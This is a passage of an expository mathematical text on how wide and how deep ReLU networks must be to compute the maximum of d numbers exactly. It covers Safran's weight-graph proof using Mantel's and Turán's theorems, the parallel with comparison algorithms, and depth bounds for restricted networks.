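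edges contains a clique of $r$ vertices. For $r = 3$ this is Mantel's theorem, and the same proof carries over by induction on $r$. In a graph without a clique of $r$ vertices, the neighbours of $v$ contain no clique of $r - 1$ vertices, so by the theorem for $r - 1$ at most $\left(1 - \frac{1}{r-2}\right)\frac{\Delta^2}{2}$ edges run between them. At most $\Delta(d-\Delta)$ edges have an end elsewhere. The sum of these two bounds is largest at $\Delta = \frac{r-2}{r-1}\,d$, where it equals Turán's number.

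The argument about two hidden layers needs only triangles. It uses Mantel's theorem in reverse: to destroy every triangle in the complete graph on $d$ vertices, we have to delete at least

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} - \frac{d^2}{4} = \frac{d^2}{4} - \frac{d}{2}$$

edges.

### Removing the biases

The first step of the proof turns the network into one that is correct on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. This is needed because the theorem assumes only that the network is correct on $[0,1]^d$, and later in the proof most of the inputs take very large negative values.

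Adding the same number to every input adds that number to the maximum. So if a network $N$ computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ on $[0,1]^d$, then

$$N\big(y_1 + \tfrac12, \dots, y_d + \tfrac12\big) - \tfrac12 = \mathrm{Max}_d(y) \quad \text{for all } y \in [-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]^d .$$

We can build this shift into the biases of the first layer and the output constant without changing the depth or width. The network is now correct in a neighbourhood of the origin.

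Close to the origin, a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and a nonzero bias $b$ does not switch. We can therefore replace it, depending on the sign of its bias after the shift:

| Bias | Output near the origin | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $b < 0$ | $0$ | none |
| $b = 0$ | $[w \cdot y]_+$ | the neuron itself |
| $b > 0$ | $w \cdot y + b$ | two neurons, $[w \cdot y]_+$ and $[-w \cdot y]_+$ |

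As in the tournament, the difference of the two neurons in the last row is $w \cdot y$. If a second-layer neuron has weight $v$ on the old neuron, it gets weights $v$ and $-v$ on the new pair, and $vb$ is added to its bias.

After these replacements the first layer has no biases, so its outputs are zero at the origin and small near it. The second-layer neurons with nonzero bias therefore do not switch near the origin either, and we can replace them in the same way. The only constant left is the one at the output. The network outputs this constant at the origin, and $\mathrm{Max}_d(0) = 0$, so the constant is zero. The replacements at most double the width of each layer.

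A network without biases is homogeneous, so scaling its input by $c > 0$ scales its output by $c$. The maximum has the same property. The two functions agree on a small ball around the origin, and every point of $\mathbb{R}^d$ can be scaled into that ball, so they agree everywhere.

This step works only for exact computation, because scaling up the input would also scale up any error the network makes in the ball, however small.

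### The weight graph

Safran starts with the complete graph that has one vertex for each input. For each first-layer neuron of the bias-free network, Safran deletes the edge between the two lowest-numbered inputs with nonzero weight in that neuron. Any other rule for choosing two such inputs would also work.

If the original network had width $n$, the bias-free network has at most $2n$ neurons in its first layer, and at least $d(d-1)/2 - 2n$ edges remain. When $n$ is at most $d^2/8 - d/4 - 1/2$, this is at least

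$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} - \frac{d^2}{4} + \frac{d}{2} + 1 = \frac{d^2}{4} + 1 .$$

By Mantel's theorem the graph then contains a triangle. Renumber the inputs so that its vertices are 1, 2 and 3.

A neuron that reads two or more inputs must read at least one input outside the triangle, because otherwise the edge we deleted for it would be one of the triangle's sides.

Neurons that depend on a single input need separate treatment because they have no pair of inputs, and so no edge to delete. In the preprint of the paper, Safran tries to exclude them by shifting the inputs by a random number $c$ between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of by $\tfrac12$. For almost every $c$, a neuron that depends on a single input has a nonzero bias after the shift, and Safran concludes that the bias-free network contains no such neurons. This is correct if the bias is negative, since we then delete the neuron, but we replace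 a neuron with a positive bias by a pair that depends on the same inputs. For instance, the neuron $[x_1]_+$ becomes $[y_1 + c]_+$ after the shift, and the pair $[y_1]_+$ and $[-y_1]_+$ after we remove the bias.

The gap does not affect the result, because these neurons are linear on the inputs used in the rest of the proof. There, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ vary between 0 and 1 and all other inputs are constant. A bias-free neuron whose only input is $x_j$ has the argument $w x_j$. If $j$ is outside the triangle, this argument is constant. If $j$ is in the triangle, the neuron outputs $w x_j$ on $[0,1]$ when $w > 0$ and zero when $w < 0$, so it switches only at the endpoint $x_j = 0$. The proof can therefore ignore such neurons, and the shift by $\tfrac12$ works as well as a random one.

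### Fixing the other inputs

The next step gives the inputs $x_4, \dots, x_d$ negative values that grow so quickly that one of them decides the state of each remaining neuron. Let $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ be the largest and the smallest absolute value among the nonzero weights of the first layer, let $W = w_{\max}/w_{\min}$, and set

$$x_i = -3\,(2W)^{\,i-3} \qquad \text{for } i = 4, \dots, d .$$

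Take a neuron with weights $w$ that reads an input outside the triangle, and let $\ell$ be the highest-numbered input that it reads. The term $w_\ell x_\ell$ has absolute value at least $3 w_{\min} (2W)^{\ell-3}$. As long as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ stay in $[0,1]$, all the other terms together have absolute value at most

$$3 w_{\max}\big(1 + 2W + \dots + (2W)^{\ell-4}\big) = 3 w_{\max}\,\frac{(2W)^{\ell-3} - 1}{2W - 1} < \frac{3 w_{\max}}{W}\,(2W)^{\ell-3} = 3 w_{\min}(2W)^{\ell-3} .$$

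The inequality holds because $2W - 1 \ge W$. So the neuron's argument has the same sign as $w_\ell x_\ell$. Since $x_\ell$ is negative, the neuron is on throughout the cube if $w_\ell < 0$ and off throughout the cube if $w_\ell > 0$.

The substitution places a three-dimensional unit cube in $\mathbb{R}^d$ so that no switching hyperplane of the first layer passes through its interior. The ridges of the maximum for the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$, $(x_1, x_3)$ and $(x_2, x_3)$ all pass through the cube.

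Each first-layer neuron is now fixed as active or inactive, so it outputs either an affine function of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ or zero. We can therefore absorb the first layer into the weights and biases of the second, which leaves a network with one hidden layer and three inputs. Since the original network is correct on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ and the other inputs are negative, this smaller network outputs $\max\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ for all inputs in $[0,1]^3$. No network with one hidden layer can do this, so the original network cannot exist.

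The contradiction does not depend on the second layer's width, so the bound is on the width $h_1$ of the first layer.

### Six inputs

For $d = 6$ the complete graph has 15 edges, and Mantel's threshold is 9. If the first layer has five bias-free neurons, at least ten edges remain and there must be a triangle. Here is one possible choice of five neurons:

| Argument of the neuron | Deleted edge | Argument after the substitution | State |
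|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 1–2 | $x_1 + 6$ | on |
| $x_3 - x_4$ | 3–4 | $x_3 + 12$ | on |
| $x_5 - x_6$ | 5–6 | $x_5 + 24$ | on |
| $x_2 + x_3 - x_4 - x_5$ | 2–3 | $x_3 - x_5 + 6$ | on |
| $x_1 - x_4 + x_6$ | 1–4 | $x_1 - 12$ | off |

The inputs 1, 3 and 5 form a triangle, since all three edges between them remain. All weights are $1$ or $-1$, so $W = 1$, and the formula assigns the values $-6$, $-12$ and $-24$ to $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$. While $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ range over $[0,1]$, no argument in the first layer changes sign, so the first layer outputs $x_1 + 6$, $x_3 + 12$, $x_5 + 24$, $x_3 - x_5 + 6$ and $0$. On this cube, the network therefore reduces to one with a single hidden layer, which cannot equal $\max\{x_1, x_3, x_5\}$ on the whole cube.

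The fourth neuron shows why the substituted values have to grow. If $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$ were equal, $x_2$ and $x_4$ would cancel in its argument and leave $x_3 - x_5$. The neuron would then switch inside the cube, along the plane of one of the ridges.

Six neurons are enough to defeat the argument. Divide the inputs into the groups 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, and let the neurons compare every pair within a group:

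$$[x_1 - x_2]_+,\; [x_1 - x_3]_+,\; [x_2 - x_3]_+,\; [x_4 - x_5]_+,\; [x_4 - x_6]_+,\; [x_5 - x_6]_+ .$$

This deletes six edges. The remaining nine join each input in one group to each input in the other, forming the triangle-free graph from Mantel's theorem. Any three inputs include two from the same group, and one of the neurons compares only those two. Fixing the other three inputs does not affect that neuron, so it still switches inside the cube and the first layer does not collapse.

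These six neurons still cannot serve as the first layer of a network for $\mathrm{Max}_6$, because their outputs stay the same when we add 1 to every input, while the maximum grows by 1. The proof uses only the weight graph, which shows which inputs each neuron depends on but not the values of the weights.

### How strong the bound is

The six-input example concerns networks that have no biases to begin with. For a general network with six inputs, Safran's formula gives only 2.5, less than half as much, because removing the biases may double the first layer. But the doubling does not have to weaken the bound. The two neurons $[w \cdot y]_+$ and $[-w \cdot y]_+$ that replace a neuron with a positive bias read the same inputs, so we delete the same edge for both. A first layer with $n$ neurons thus removes at most $n$ edges, and a triangle remains whenever $n < d^2/4 - d/2$. The same proof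 therefore shows that the width is at least

$$\frac{d^2}{4} - \frac{d}{2} ,$$

which is about twice Safran's bound.

| Inputs $d$ | Ridges of $\mathrm{Max}_d$ | Counting pieces on a line: width at least | Safran's formula: width above | One edge per original neuron: width at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 3 | 27 | 56 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 7 | 495 | 992 |
| 256 | 32,640 | 15 | 8,127 | 16,256 |
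| 1,024 | 523,776 | 31 | 130,815 | 261,632 |

The number of ridges and both bounds from the weight graph grow like $d^2$, whereas the bound from counting pieces grows like $\sqrt d$. The knockout tournament for 256 inputs has width 384 but uses eight hidden layers. A network with only two hidden layers needs a first layer more than twenty times as wide, even by Safran's weaker formula.

For small $d$ the formula is less useful, because it exceeds $d$ only when there are at least eleven inputs, and a simpler argument already shows that the first layer needs at least $d$ neurons. Safran and colleagues use this argument to prove a bound for networks of any depth. If the first layer has fewer than $d$ neurons, some direction $v \ne 0$ is perpendicular to all their weight vectors. Moving the input along $v$ changes none of the first layer's arguments, so the output stays constant. We can assume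 that $v_1$ is the coordinate of $v$ with the largest absolute value and that it is positive, replacing $v$ with $-v$ if necessary. But then, where $x_1$ is the largest input, a small move along $v$ increases the maximum.

Mantel's theorem also gives a stronger lower bound than simple counting. The proof shows that every set of three inputs must be covered by a first-layer neuron, meaning one that reads at least two of the three and no other input. There are $d(d-1)(d-2)/6$ such sets. A neuron that reads exactly two inputs covers $d - 2$ of them, a neuron that reads three covers one, and any other neuron covers none. Counting therefore requires at least $d(d-1)/6$ neurons, or 10,880 for $d = 256$. This bound is too low because two-input neurons that share an input cover a common set. With six inputs, for instance, there are 20 sets and each neuron covers at most four, so five neurons could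 cover them all only if no set were covered twice. But among any five pairs drawn from six inputs, two pairs share an input, so both cover the same set.

The bound applies to the number of first-layer neurons that depend on exactly two or three inputs, so it constrains the weights as well as the width. If every first-layer neuron depends on four or more inputs, a network with two hidden layers cannot compute $\mathrm{Max}_d$ for any $d \ge 4$, however many neurons it has. Random initial weights are in practice all nonzero, so training would have to set almost all the weights of many thousands of neurons to exactly zero before the network could compute $\mathrm{Max}_{256}$.

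The constant $1/4$ is not the best possible either. Zimmermann cites a lower bound by Lu on the width of the first layer that is close to $d^2/2$, almost one neuron for each ridge.

### The earlier version with random inputs

The 2023 proof by Safran and colleagues uses a similar graph, but it deals with approximation and measures the average squared error over the cube $[0,1]^d$. A network's behaviour at inputs like $-3(2W)^{d-3}$ doesn't affect this error, so the proof sets the other inputs to random values between 0 and 1 instead of making them very negative.

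The edge deleted for a neuron joins the two inputs on which it has its largest weights in absolute value. If the first layer has at most $d^2/5$ neurons, at least $d(d-1)/2 - d^2/5$ edges remain. For $d > 10$ this is more than $d^2/4$, so the graph contains a triangle. Every first-layer neuron then has at least one of its two largest weights on an input outside the triangle.

The three inputs of the triangle range over a tiny cube with side $d^{-6}$, placed between $1 - 1/d$ and $1$. The other inputs are random numbers between $0$ and $1 - 1/d$, so the maximum is always one of the three. If a neuron's largest weight inside the triangle is $u$, its argument changes by at most $3|u|d^{-6}$ across the cube. If its largest weight outside the triangle is more than $|u|d^{-4}$ in absolute value, the random input with that weight spreads the argument over a much wider range, so the neuron switches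 inside the cube with probability at most about $3/d^2$. The probability that any of the $d^2/5$ neurons switches is then at most about $3/5$. So with probability about $2/5$ or more, the whole first layer keeps its state across the cube and collapses as before.

Neurons that depend almost entirely on one input are a special case here too. If all weights outside the triangle are at most $|u|d^{-4}$, the randomness of the other inputs hardly affects the neuron, and it switches when one of the three inputs is close to a particular value. Safran and colleagues choose the position of the tiny cube to avoid these values. Each neuron rules out an interval of length at most $2d^{-3}$, so $d^2/5$ neurons rule out a total length of at most $2/(5d)$. The available length is $1/d$, which leaves room for the cube.

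After the collapse, a network with one hidden layer has to approximate the maximum of three numbers on the tiny cube. Such a network cannot equal the maximum, but it can come as close as we like if it is wide enough. The proof therefore needs a lower bound on its error, which Safran and colleagues could prove only for weights of at most exponential size. In the exact version, the impossibility holds for all weights, and so does the width bound.

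However, the exact version shows much less about the size of the error. Suppose that the nonzero weights of the first layer differ by at most a factor of 10, and that $d = 256$. The substitution then sets the last input to $-3 \cdot 20^{253}$. Because the network is homogeneous, we can scale the inputs down to ordinary size, but the three free inputs then vary over a range of less than $20^{-253}$. The proof shows that a network that is too narrow must be wrong somewhere, but the region used in the proof may be far too small to noticeably affect the average error.

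## Extending the bound to deeper networks

The proof for two hidden layers removes the first layer and leaves a network that would have to compute the maximum of three inputs. If the first layer is narrower, the weight graph contains a clique of $r > 3$ inputs, and the remaining network computes $\mathrm{Max}_r$. When the network has three or more hidden layers, we can repeat this step on the remaining network until one hidden layer is left.

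Safran used this to prove a bound that covers many depths at once. Let $2 \le L \le \log_2(\log_2 d) - 1$. Then every network with $L$ hidden layers that equals $\mathrm{Max}_d$ on $[0,1]^d$ has width at least

$$0.1\, d^{\,1 + \frac{1}{2^{L-1}-1}} .$$

The condition on $L$ requires $d \ge 2^{2^{L+1}}$, and each additional layer squares this minimum. The table gives the bound at the smallest $d$ that the theorem covers.

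| Hidden layers | Exponent of $d$ | Smallest $d$ covered | Width at least | Width divided by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 6,554 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 65,536 | 264,225 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8/7 | 4,294,967,296 | about 10.2 billion | 2.4 |

The simple bound of $d$ neurons in the first layer holds at every depth. For four hidden layers, the new bound is only 2.4 times as large when $d$ is about 4.3 billion, and this ratio doubles only when $d$ increases by a factor of 128. The advantage is larger for three hidden layers. For $d = 65{,}536$, counting linear pieces along a line gives a minimum width of only 40, and the knockout tournament, which uses sixteen hidden layers, has width 98,304.

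### Where the exponent comes from

Suppose that every hidden layer has $n$ neurons. Turán's theorem implies that a graph with $d$ vertices that lacks $m$ of the possible edges contains a clique of at least

$$\frac{d^2}{2m + d}$$

vertices. Removing the biases may double the first layer, so the weight graph lacks up to $2n$ edges. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, a clique of about $d^2/(4n)$ inputs remains.

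Now write $n = d^{1+a}$ and ignore the constant 4. After the first layer is gone, about $d^2/d^{1+a} = d^{1-a}$ inputs remain. The second layer has the same width but faces fewer inputs, so removing it leaves $d^{2(1-a) - (1+a)} = d^{1-3a}$. The third leaves $d^{1-7a}$. In general, each step turns an exponent $e$ into $2e - (1+a)$, and after $j$ layers the exponent is

$$1 - (2^j - 1)\,a .$$

The factor $2^j$ appears because each step squares the ratio $s/(4n)$, where $s$ is the number of remaining inputs and $n$ is the number of neurons. If the next step leaves $s^2/(4n)$ inputs, the new ratio is $s^2/(4n)^2 = (s/(4n))^2$.

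A network with $L$ hidden layers allows $L - 1$ such steps. The last hidden layer must then compute the maximum of the remaining inputs on its own, which is impossible for three or more. If $1 - (2^{L-1} - 1)a$ is positive, the number of remaining inputs grows with $d$, so for large $d$ there is a contradiction. The network can therefore exist only if $a$ is at least about

$$\frac{1}{2^{L-1} - 1} .$$

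For three hidden layers, the lower bound on width is of order $d^{1+1/3}$. A network of width $d^{1.2}$, for example, would leave about $d^{0.8}$ inputs after one step and $d^{0.4}$ after two, which is too many for the one remaining layer.

### The induction

To turn this into a proof, let $\alpha_L = 1/(2^{L-1}-1)$. The exponents for consecutive depths fit together because

$$(1 - \alpha_L)(1 + \alpha_{L-1}) = 1 + \alpha_L .$$

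For $L = 3$ this is $\frac23 \cdot 2 = \frac43$. The induction starts at $L = 2$, where the bound $d^2/8 - d/4 - 1/2$ is at least $0.1\,d^2$ for all $d \ge 12$.

Suppose the theorem holds for $L - 1$ hidden layers, and that some network with $L$ hidden layers and width at most $0.1\,d^{1+\alpha_L}$ computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ on the unit cube. Safran derives a contradiction in four steps:

1. Removing the biases gives a network of width at most $0.2\,d^{1+\alpha_L}$ that is correct on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$.
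2. The weight graph therefore lacks at most $0.2\,d^{1+\alpha_L}$ edges, and Turán's theorem gives a clique of $r \ge 2.1\,d^{1-\alpha_L}$ inputs. Renumber the inputs so that these come first.
3. Set $x_i = -r\,(2W)^{i-r}$ for $i > r$, where $W$ is again the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero weight in the first layer. No first-layer neuron changes state on $[0,1]^r$, so the second layer can absorb the first. This leaves a network with $L - 1$ hidden layers and width at most $0.2\,d^{1+\alpha_L}$ that computes $\mathrm{Max}_r$ on $[0,1]^r$.
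4. By the theorem for $L - 1$ hidden layers, the width of this network is at least
$$0.1\, r^{1+\alpha_{L-1}} \ge 0.1 \cdot 2.1^{\,1+\alpha_{L-1}}\, d^{(1-\alpha_L)(1+\alpha_{L-1})} \ge 0.21\, d^{1+\alpha_L} ,$$
which is more than $0.2\,d^{1+\alpha_L}$.

The fourth step applies the theorem to $r$ inputs and $L - 1$ hidden layers, so $r$ must be large enough for that depth. This holds because $r > \sqrt d$, and taking the square root of $d$ lowers $\log_2(\log_2 d)$ by exactly one. Neurons with a single input need the same separate treatment as before, and they are linear on the cube at every stage.

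Suppose a network with three hidden layers of width 264,000 computes the maximum of $d = 65{,}536$ numbers. Removing its biases at most doubles the width, to 528,000. The weight graph then contains a clique of at least 3,830 inputs, so a network with two hidden layers of width at most 528,000 would compute the maximum of 3,830 numbers. That requires a width of more than 1.8 million, so the original network cannot exist.

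### The constants and the range of $d$

The constant 2.1 must exceed 2 because the first step doubles the width. Deleting $0.2\,d^{1+\alpha_L}$ edges from a graph with $d^2/2$ edges would leave a clique of $2.5\,d^{1-\alpha_L}$ inputs. The complete graph has only $d(d-1)/2$ edges, which is $d/2$ fewer, so the clique is smaller. The condition on $L$ guarantees that $d^{\alpha_L} \ge 16$, which keeps the factor 2.5 from dropping below 2.1.

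Safran chose these numbers for simplicity and estimates that the constant 0.1 could rise to 0.5 for large depths. One way to get there is to stop counting the doubling, because the opposite pair $[g]_+$ and $[-g]_+$ that replaces a neuron with a positive bias costs only one edge, as with two hidden layers. If we later shift the inputs and remove biases again, the two neurons either stay as they are or one disappears and the other splits into a new opposite pair. The number of such pairs and single neurons in a layer therefore never exceeds the original width $n$. Each step then takes $s$ inputs to at least

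$$\frac{s^2}{2n + s},$$

rounded up, and the network is impossible if more than two inputs are left after $L - 1$ steps. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this gives a minimum width of about

$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{1+\alpha_L} .$$

For two hidden layers this is $d^2/4$, which matches the bound obtained by deleting one edge per original neuron. The factor in front of $d^{1+\alpha_L}$ rises from $1/4$ towards $1/2$ as $L$ grows. For three hidden layers and $d = 65{,}536$, the recursion rules out width 1,026,000, almost four times the figure in the first table.

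The recursion also applies to values of $d$ outside the theorem's range. The next table gives the widths, rounded down, up to which the recursion rules out a network.

| Inputs $d$ | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 249,000 | 3,600 | below 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 249 billion | 39 million | 2.9 million |

For a thousand inputs, the theorem applies only to two hidden layers, but the recursion also shows that three hidden layers need a width of more than 3.6 times the number of inputs. With four hidden layers, the recursion gives a weaker bound than the simple one of $d$.

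### Why the bound becomes linear

To see where the method runs out, let the width equal the number of inputs, $n = d$. The recursion then leaves at least $d/3$ inputs after one step, $d/21$ after two, $d/903$ after three and $d/1{,}631{,}721$ after four. A contradiction needs more than two inputs after $L - 1$ steps:

| Hidden layers | Width $d$ is too small whenever $d$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
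| 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 1,806 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 |
| 6 | about 10.7 trillion |

Each threshold is roughly the square of the one before it, so for a given $d$ the recursion improves on the linear bound only up to about $\log_2(\log_2 d)$ hidden layers. With a billion inputs, the improvement stops after five layers.

Safran's formula behaves in the same way. At the largest $L$ in its range, $d^{\alpha_L}$ is slightly above 16 for large $d$, so the bound is about $1.6\,d$. A few layers beyond that range, the formula would fall below $d$. For example, when $2^{L-1} - 1 = \log_2 d$, $d^{\alpha_L}$ equals 2 and the formula gives $0.2\,d$.

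A somewhat wider network hardly changes this, because a layer can remove a large fraction of the inputs only if there are already many neurons per input, and the next layer then has many more neurons per remaining input. The knockout tournament needs $\log_2 d$ hidden layers at width $3d/2$. Between about $\log_2(\log_2 d)$ and $\log_2 d$ hidden layers, the argument from Turán's theorem gives no stronger bound than the $d$ neurons required in the first layer.

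### Why the induction works for more layers

A proof that networks with $L - 1$ hidden layers cannot compute a function rarely helps to prove the same for $L$ hidden layers. For example, the crease argument for one hidden layer fails for two. An argument that describes every function a network can compute has to be redone for each added layer.

Safran's induction avoids such a description by removing layers from the input side. Removing the first layer requires knowing only which inputs each of its neurons depends on, whatever the later layers compute. The step can then be repeated for two reasons. First, if some inputs are very negative, the maximum of all $d$ inputs is the maximum of the others, so the smaller network also computes a maximum. Second, the step requires the network to be correct only on a unit cube, and it produces a network that is correct on a lower-dimensional unit cube.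 We can therefore shift this network, remove its biases and extend it to all of $\mathbb{R}^r$ just as we did with the first one.

The substituted numbers can be enormous, and they end up in the biases of the smaller network. This is not a problem because the theorem does not limit the size of the weights. The ratio $W$ is recalculated at each step from the weights of the current first layer.

The sawtooth bounds and *Every Layer Counts* also separate many depths, but their target functions change with the depth and involve exponential scales. The hierarchy for $\mathrm{Max}_d$ uses the same function at all depths, and the slope of that function never exceeds 1. However, the gap is much smaller, polynomial instead of exponential.

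The induction has to end at one hidden layer, because the result of Brunck and colleagues rules out a similar impossibility theorem for two.

### Finding a maximum in rounds of comparisons

The same exponents appeared decades earlier in the study of parallel algorithms. In 1975 Leslie Valiant introduced a model in which an algorithm learns about $N$ numbers only by comparing pairs of them. In each round it compares a set of pairs at once, then uses the results to choose the next set. The question is how many comparisons per round it needs to find the largest number in $k$ rounds.

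Lecture slides by Harald Räcke give the lower bound as a game against an adversary, who decides the results as the algorithm goes along. Suppose that $s$ numbers could still be the largest and that the algorithm makes $p$ comparisons in the next round. Draw a graph with a vertex for each of the $s$ candidates and an edge for each pair of them that the algorithm compares. By Turán's theorem, there are at least

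$$\frac{s^2}{2p + s}$$

candidates of which no two have been compared. The adversary declares each of these larger than all the other numbers. This is consistent with all earlier results, and the algorithm still knows nothing about the order within the set. So at least $s^2/(2p+s)$ candidates remain.

This is the same recursion as for networks, with comparisons in place of neurons. The network proof uses Turán's theorem to find a set of inputs that are all joined to each other in the weight graph, while this proof uses it to find a set of numbers with no two joined by a comparison. Both proofs use the same statement of the theorem because the two graphs are complements.

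The exponents agree as well. Pippenger (1987), in *Sorting and Selecting in Rounds*, credits Häggkvist and Hell with showing that selecting an element of given rank in $k$ rounds requires on the order of

$$N^{\,1 + \frac{1}{2^k - 1}}$$

comparisons, and that this many also suffice for finding the minimum. By symmetry the same holds for the maximum. Braverman, Mao and Peres (2019), in *Sorted Top-k in Rounds*, give the first two cases for the related task of finding the $k$ largest items. One round takes on the order of $N^2$ comparisons and two rounds take $N^{4/3}$.

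A network with $L$ hidden layers has the same exponent as an algorithm with $L - 1$ rounds, because the network proof removes every hidden layer except the last. The last hidden layer can still compute the maximum of two numbers, while an algorithm must end with a single candidate. This difference affects only the constant.

For comparisons, a simple algorithm shows that the bound is nearly tight. It finds the largest of 1,000 numbers in two rounds. The first round divides the numbers into 100 groups of ten and compares all pairs within each group, which takes 4,500 comparisons. The second compares all pairs among the 100 winners, which takes 4,950. By the recursion, every two-round algorithm makes at least 4,656 comparisons in one of its rounds. A one-round algorithm would have to compare all 499,500 pairs.

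The argument also works for problems that do not involve order. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025) studies algorithms that query pairs of items over $r$ rounds to learn how $N$ items are divided into groups. After the first round, Turán's theorem gives a large set of items in which no pair has been queried, and the algorithm has to solve the problem on this set with one fewer round. The resulting bound is again of order $N^{1+1/(2^r-1)}$.

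### What a ReLU neuron can do that a comparison cannot

The older result does not imply the bound for networks, because a neuron is more powerful than a comparison in two ways. First, it can take any number of inputs at once. For instance, the neuron $[x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4]_+$ tests which of two sums is larger, which no single comparison of two inputs can do. Second, it outputs a quantity, while a comparison has only two possible results. The neuron $[x_1 - x_2]_+$ outputs how far $x_1$ lies above $x_2$, and later layers can add such amounts with any weights. On the other hand, an algorithm can choose its next comparisons based on earlier results, while a network's weights are the same for every input. An algorithm also only has to identify the largest number, while the network must output its value.

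After Safran's substitution, a single input determines the neuron's state, so a neuron with many inputs is no more useful than one that compares two. The neuron's output is also an affine function of the remaining inputs, which the next layer could compute without the neuron.

A similar idea had already extended Valiant's bound to much stronger machines. In *One, Two, Three . . . Infinity* (1985), Fich, Meyer auf der Heide and colleagues studied computers with $N$ processors that communicate through a shared memory. Each processor starts with one of the $N$ input numbers and can do any calculation, however complicated, in a single step. They proved that finding the maximum still takes on the order of $\log\log N$ steps.

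Their adversary limits the inputs to a set of integers on which the memory address a processor uses either does not depend on the number it knows or is different for every value of that number. Ramsey theory, which finds orderly patterns inside any sufficiently large structure, guarantees that such a set exists. The adversary also keeps a set of undecided numbers such that each processor knows at most one of them. After every step, it draws an edge between two undecided numbers if some processor would now know both, and it keeps a subset with no edges between its members. Since each processor reads one memory cell per step, there are at most $N$ edges, and the size of the set follows the same recursion with $p = N$. According to *Complexity of Parallel Sorting*, this shows that a comparison algorithm is essentially as good as such a machine for finding the maximum when the inputs may come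 from a large enough set.

Neural networks do not fit this model either, because a neuron takes the outputs of the entire previous layer at once. If the adversary deleted the edge between every pair of inputs that a neuron depends on, a single neuron with no zero weights would remove all the edges, and no two inputs would be left to continue with. Safran's proof can delete just one edge per neuron because a ReLU neuron combines all its inputs into one weighted sum and changes state only on the hyperplane where that sum is zero. The neuron is affine around inputs far enough from this hyperplane.

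## Two hidden layers suffice when width is unlimited

In 2021 Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that the knockout tournament uses the fewest possible layers, so that $\mathrm{Max}_d$ needs $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ hidden layers however wide the network is. Equivalently, they conjectured that no network with $L$ hidden layers computes the maximum of $2^L + 1$ numbers. The case $L = 1$ is the impossibility result for three numbers, and the first open case was whether two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five numbers.

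Several groups proved the conjecture, or a weaker depth bound, for networks with an extra restriction. The conjecture is false without restrictions. A formula for five numbers refuted it in 2025, and a computer search extended the result to twelve numbers in July 2026. In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers suffice for every piecewise linear function.

### Depth bounds for restricted networks

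Both the restricted bounds and the later constructions rely on a dictionary between functions and polytopes, which are convex hulls of finitely many points. The support function of a polytope $P$ is

$$h_P(x) = \max_{p \in P}\; p \cdot x .$$

$\mathrm{Max}_d$ is the support function of the simplex $\Delta$ with corners at the unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$, because $e_i \cdot x = x_i$. The sum of the support functions of $A$ and $B$ is the support function of the Minkowski sum $A + B$, the set of all points $a + b$ with $a$ in $A$ and $b$ in $B$. Their maximum is the support function of the convex hull of $A \cup B$.

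We can therefore read a network without biases as building polytopes. The first hidden layer builds line segments, which are hulls of two points, and the weighted sums that follow add them. A sum of segments is a zonotope, such as a parallelogram or a cube. The second hidden layer forms hulls of two zonotopes, and the output layer adds these hulls. Because some weights are negative, the network computes a difference $h_Q - h_P$, so it computes $\mathrm{Max}_d$ exactly when $\Delta + P = Q$.

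Haase, Hertrich and Loho used this dictionary in 2023 to prove the conjecture for networks with integer weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks with Bounded Depth*, extended their argument to many fractional weights. For five numbers and two hidden layers it goes as follows. Fixing $x_5 = 0$ turns $\Delta$ into the simplex in four dimensions with corners $0, e_1, \dots, e_4$. Multiply all volumes by $4!$, so that this simplex has volume 1 and every polytope with integer corners has integer volume. For two such polytopes,

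$$\mathrm{Vol}(A + B) = \mathrm{Vol}(A) + 4V_1 + 6V_2 + 4V_3 + \mathrm{Vol}(B),$$

where $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ are integers that depend on $A$ and $B$. The volume of a sum is thus even or odd according to the sum of the volumes.

The hull of two zonotopes with integer corners has even volume. We can cut it into four-dimensional parallelepipeds and hulls of two parallelepipeds whose dimensions add up to three. The volume of an $i$-dimensional parallelepiped, scaled by $i!$ in the same way, is a multiple of $i!$ and so even for $i \ge 2$. In each hull of two parallelepipeds, one has dimension at least two, and its volume divides the volume of the hull. All pieces therefore have even volume, and so do $P$ and $Q$. Since $\Delta$ has volume 1, $\Delta + P = Q$ is impossible.

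For $L$ hidden layers the same argument works in dimension $2^L$. Averkov and colleagues replaced 2 with an arbitrary prime $p$ and worked in dimension $p^L$. Suppose all weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of $N$, and $p$ does not divide $N$. Clearing the denominators gives an integer network that computes a power of $N$ times the maximum. The volume of the corresponding simplex is then a power of $N$, which $p$ does not divide, so the contradiction remains. $\mathrm{Max}_d$ therefore needs at least $\lceil \log_p d \rceil$ hidden layers. For decimal fractions $N = 10$, and the smallest prime that does not divide 10 is 3, so the bound is $\lceil \log_3 d \rceil$.

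Two other restrictions concern cancellation. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho considered networks whose neurons have creases only where two inputs are equal, as in the computer-assisted proof of Hertrich and colleagues. They proved that such networks need on the order of $\log \log d$ layers. Valerdi proved the conjecture for input-convex networks, which allow no negative weights after the first layer. Without subtraction there is no polytope $P$, so the network has to build $\Delta$ from sums and convex hulls. Valerdi also proved that, for any number of layers, some convex piecewise linear function of four variables cannot be computed without subtraction in that many layers.

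| Restriction on the network | Hidden layers that $\mathrm{Max}_d$ needs | Proof |
|---|---|---|
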